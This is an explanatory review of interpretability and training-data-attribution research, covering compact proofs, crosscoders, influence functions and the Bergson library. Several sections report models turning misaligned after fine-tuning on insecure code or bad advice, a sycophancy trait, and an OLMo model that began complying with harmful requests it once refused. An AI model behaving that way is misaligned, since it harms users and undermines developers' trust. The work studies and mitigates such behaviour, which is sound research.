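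Proof length is only one measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three others: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They note that different measures may rank explanations differently. Proof length can differ from all three of these measures. As Gross pointed out, a loop is a short program but may take a very large number of steps to run. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, also grade explanations by faithfulness and complexity, and treat the search for a good one as a constrained optimisation problem.

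### Noise

The most serious technical obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Trained weights never match an explanation exactly, and the remainder often looks random. In practice these small errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to show that they can't add up. This is hard to do with little computation when the errors have no pattern to exploit.

In the slides for the Topos Institute talk, Gross and colleagues give an example from the transformers, whose attention pattern depends on a product of four matrices. Once the main pattern is removed, the largest difference within a row of the remainder is about 1.8. Finding this number by multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation. The bound on the slide that needs the least computation avoids the multiplication and gives about 97, more than fifty times too high. The group networks have the same problem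 on a smaller scale. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in those proofs goes into the error terms, since the idealised model's margin takes very little computation.

Gross suggested that researchers could fine-tune a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Some of the noise comes from other circuits that the network needs, and for this they might rearrange the weights into a systematic pattern with a known bound. Both remedies change the network, so the resulting proof covers the new network and not the original. Filan proposed estimating the errors from a random sample of entries, which Gross thought promising, but this gives up the worst-case guarantee.

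### Larger models

Brute force can establish the accuracy of the group networks without a compact proof, but it quickly becomes impractical for larger tasks. Gross estimated that checking every sequence takes about a minute for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4 for one that finds the largest of twenty. Compact proofs would be most valuable at that scale, but errors can also grow through more layers.

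In the interview, Gross said they had met no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, but they were much less hopeful about models as companies deploy them. Unless a model was retrained to be easier to interpret, they didn't expect proofs to do much more than run it on every input and merge a few nearly identical cases. Their optimism therefore applies mainly to high-stakes uses where developers would be willing to retrain the model.

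Filan also asked what such a proof should establish, since good average performance on known data doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe or answers that only look good. Gross replied that a proof could cover a much wider range of inputs, with a second model judging whether each output is safe. The judge wouldn't have to be perfect, they said, because a sufficiently compact proof would reveal which parts of the model matter for safety. Filan said this made them more pessimistic, since so much now depended on obtaining the compact proof, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. For guarantees about behaviour, Gross would rather have a model write ordinary code and prove things about that code. Gross also said the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and turned into a way of measuring explanations. The S5 results support its use for measuring explanations much better than its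 use for obtaining proofs.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which lists Gross as a corresponding author, extends the method to small language models that write children's stories. Previously, researchers had to devise a proof by hand for each model and task. The new approach uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the language model's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. If a layer can stretch differences by a factor of K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer adds. With K = 3, four layers could multiply an initial error by 81. The resulting guarantee is vacuous for the full model, but not within a single multilayer-perceptron layer, the kind that contains the ReLU-like step.

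Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof treats the strongest one as if it acted alone. The paper turns this error into a measure of how much features interact, and uses it as a penalty when training crosscoders. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. When only the strongest feature was kept at each second-layer neuron, a crosscoder trained with a suitable penalty preserved 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

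## Tracing model behaviour to training data

The work on group networks explains how a trained network computes its answers. Jaburi's later papers are about training data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

The obvious way to measure a training example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for each of a million examples takes a million training runs, and even then chance differences between runs can hide the effect of a single example. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the result of retraining without actually retraining the model.

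### Influence functions

The main tool in these papers is the influence function, which needs only the trained model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write it as

dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, zₘ).

θ\* stands for the model's trained weights, zₘ for the m-th training example, and wₘ for how much that example counts in training. The behaviour φ has to be a number, such as the model's loss on a test question. The left side is the rate at which φ changes as wₘ increases.

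On the right, the gradient ∇φ lists how φ responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇ℓ does the same for the loss on the example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. At a minimum, the loss gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. If one example counts for slightly more, the weights shift until the gradients cancel again, by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇ℓ. The dot product of this shift with ∇φ gives the effect on the behaviour.

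For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss on a training number z is ½(θ − z)². Training on 1, 2 and 6 sets θ to their mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so with φ = θ the influence of that example is 3. Removing the 6 lowers its share of the average loss by 1/3, so the predicted change in θ is −1, from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The predicted change has the right sign but is too small, because the formula describes tiny changes and removing a third of the data is a large one.

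Language models add further problems. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, but developers rarely train neural networks that far. The Hessian is also far too big to use directly, with 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million weights. EK-FAC, a common approximation, builds it from much smaller matrices for each layer. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. Gradient similarity ignores curvature and checks only whether two gradients point the same way. With so many approximations, the scores are predictions, and the real test is to remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing random ones.

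### Emergent misalignment

Jaburi is first author of *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, a 2025 paper with Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose for the NeurIPS Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Searching the training data for text similar to those answers would be a poor way to find the cause, since the answers look nothing like the code.

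Influence functions need a φ with a gradient, and "gives harmful answers" doesn't have one. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The fine-tuned model answers each prompt several times, and a second language model scores the answers. Suppose four answers get harmfulness scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1. Subtracting their mean of 5 gives weights of +4, +3, −3 and −4. The gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, combined using these weights, serve as ∇φ. The result points towards the harmful answers and away from the harmless ones, while whatever they share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

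According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering out the data this method identified as responsible reduced emergent misalignment as much as, and in some cases more than, filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text. Sindlinger and colleagues cite another finding from the 2025 paper, that EK-FAC and the version without curvature often perform equally well. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a version of the paper with nine authors, Jaburi again first, who submitted it to the ICLR 2026 conference and later withdrew it.

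*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, from September 2026, is probably the successor to this work. Jaburi is the second of its five authors. According to its contributions statement, Jaburi helped to design the experiments and had taken part in a previous version of the work, while Paulo designed and ran most of the experiments and wrote the first draft.

### Which bad advice does the damage

Paulo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad advice about one subject, either careers, cars or education. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each, and had another model rate every answer from 0 to 9, counting those below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the answers were rated as aligned. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, about 45% were rated as misaligned.

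Next they removed a fifth of the career examples and retrained, 12 times for each way of choosing them:

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

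The examples therefore differ in how much misalignment they produce, and the influence scores rank them better than WildGuard does. The scores are also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time, the more influential groups generally produced more misalignment.

As a remedy, though, a drop from 45% to 40% is small. Even examples with low influence do harm. Training on just the least influential 5% still made about 20% of the answers misaligned, compared with up to 60% for a different 5%. Part of the difference may also have little to do with *emergent* misalignment, because models trained on the least influential fifth learned the narrow task less well. They gave bad advice on the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

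WildGuard was also at a disadvantage because it is designed to separate harmful text from harmless text, and every example in these datasets was bad advice. When the data was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC. A classifier may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to clean a mixed dataset.

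The rankings transfer poorly between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. Paulo and colleagues also have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tends to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities had a weaker effect than choosing by influence.

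### Bergson and the price of accuracy

The software behind these experiments is Bergson, an open-source library that EleutherAI described in a June 2026 paper. Jaburi is second of nine authors, and the paper has no contributions statement. Quirke and colleagues sort the methods in the library into three families:

- **Unrolled differentiation** treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works backwards through every step of it. The library's version is MAGIC.
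- **Approximate unrolling** divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. SOURCE works this way.
- **Influence functions**, including EK-FAC and TrackStar, use a single saved copy of the model.

To compare them, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the WikiText dataset and retrained it 400 times with different parts of the data left out. For each retrained model, they added up the scores of the examples involved to predict its loss on a test item. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over 50 test items. A correlation of 1 means the predictions ranked the models perfectly, and 0 means no relationship.

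| Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC is nearly exact, but it has to perform the training run itself and then work back through it. If a developer has released only a model's final weights, MAGIC can therefore be used only for fine-tuning. TrackStar can store compressed gradients once and reuse them for any number of queries, so it is best suited to very large datasets. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows.

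They also tried MAGIC on a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its original training data. They fine-tuned it on related material, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that MAGIC ranked highest. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

The bad-advice experiments relied on EK-FAC and gradient similarity. Although a correlation of 0.257 is low, a noisy ranking can still pick out a large group of examples, such as a fifth of 5,900 (1,180), whose average influence is high. It is a much weaker basis for attributing a behaviour to any one example.

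### Attribution to a direction inside the model

Another weakness of influence functions is that they often pick out training examples that share words with the test answer rather than its meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

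Kowal, of FAR.AI, led the project. Jaburi is the third of nine authors, and the paper does not state what each contributed. The team replaced the test answer with a direction in the model's activations. Earlier research had found directions that track traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If v is such a direction and a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for an input x, the behaviour becomes φ = v·a(x), and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge question, this version identified training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

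The same formula leads to two much cheaper methods. The first step is to drop the Hessian. The second is to ignore how the weights connect the activations on the test input to those on the training example. What remains is −v·g, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Since −g points roughly from the model's current answer towards the training answer, Kowal and colleagues replace it with a difference of activations:

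v·[a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)].

This is Projection Difference, which other researchers had already proposed. Leaving out the model's own answer gives Vector Filter, v·a(training answer), which measures how strongly a training example activates the direction. The only justification for the second step is efficiency, so the derivation shows what the shortcuts leave out but can't guarantee that they work.

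On 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, compared with 57 for Vector Filter and 142 for Projection Difference. Vector Filter was therefore over 20 times faster and Projection Difference about eight times faster, although FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* describes both shortcuts as over 20 times faster.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using datasets that were half harmless and half flawed. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, filtering by Concept Influence changed the retrained model most on all four datasets. The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but became unreliable when it didn't. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in a dataset of school mathematics with wrong answers. Wrong sums probably don't activate an "evil" direction much,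 even if training on thousands of them makes the model worse.

Vector Filter, the method that needed the least compute, performed best on ordinary data. The team trained Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

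Data related to a direction is not always its cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces such internal features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text therefore seems to matter as well as the subject.

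### Where social reasoning comes from

The largest of these studies concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues asked in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) which parts of OLMo3-7B's pretraining data support social reasoning. Jaburi is sixth of eleven authors, and the June preprint lists them under both EleutherAI and MATS. Its main text doesn't specify who did what. The paper appeared at COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

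The study relies on training data that Ai2 released along with its OLMo model. Matlin and colleagues sorted web documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, about 5.7 million in total. They scored every document with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each category, because they considered individual document scores too noisy to interpret. They took the document gradients from the base model and the gradients for the test questions from a version trained to follow instructions.

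They used four multiple-choice tests: one of reasoning and one of knowledge for social subjects, and the same pair for science and technology. The pattern of influence across the 576 categories for SocialIQA, the social reasoning test, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other test, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Documentation and technical material had the most influence on those three, while literature, social life and customer-support pages had more influence on SocialIQA.

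To check this, the team used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic. The last column below shows the median extra accuracy lost when they unlearned influential documents instead of random ones.

| Test | Influence of "literature × customer support" (standard deviations from the mean) | Extra damage (percentage points) |
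|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | +16.00 | +1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −1.92 | −0.26 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (knowledge) | −7.31 | +0.17 |
| MMLU STEM (knowledge) | −5.75 | +0.20 |

Only the SocialIQA effect is clear. The two MMLU effects are close to zero, and for ARC-Challenge the influential documents mattered slightly less than random ones. The check also covers whole topics, so it doesn't directly test the strange prominence of customer-support pages about literature.

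The abstract on the MATS website adds results for two other open models, Comma and DCLM. Matlin and colleagues report that unlearning again had selective effects, but the map of influential categories differed for each model and its data. This resembles the poor transfer between models in the bad-advice study. Ai2 also cautions against treating the findings as a recipe, such as adding more literature.

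### How far to trust the scores

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in cases where they knew which training data should matter. They used Bergson and thank Jaburi for general advice and comments. The study therefore has links to the people whose tools it evaluates, though its results are mixed.

The team trained two GPT-2-type models for each of four grammatical patterns, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without the sentences containing the pattern. One pattern concerns which quantifiers can follow "there are", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". If only the first model preferred the correct sentence, it must have needed the removed sentences to learn this, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. To isolate the pattern, the team subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence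 on the correct one. They did the same for facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of.

With the best method and the largest training set, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the "there are" pattern. The figure was only 30% for reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") and at most 35% for facts. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the reflexives every time. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method and gradient similarity was the weakest, although the two approaches were nearly equal in the bad-advice experiments.

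A top-ranked sentence can be relevant without containing the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-ranked grammar sentences without the pattern were related in some such way. They didn't retrain the models without these sentences, which would be necessary to tell whether the sentences helped. The models were also small, and each came from a single training run.

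The Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* does use retraining, and its results are the most discouraging. It tests language-model judges, probes and gradient methods including EK-FAC, and for most behaviours none did better than removing random data. For example, removing 10% of the documents, chosen by attribution, didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings are valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

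Filtering has also worked outside artificial datasets. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* covers a version of OLMo 2 7B that had started complying with harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing the data that a probe flagged and retraining significantly reduced this compliance. The results may differ because some behaviours have more concentrated causes than others. If a limited set of examples pushes a model towards something the rest of the data counteracts, removing them should help. But a habit of phrasing may be reinforced slightly by each of thousands of documents, or may predate this stage of training, and in either case no 10% of the data is responsible for it.
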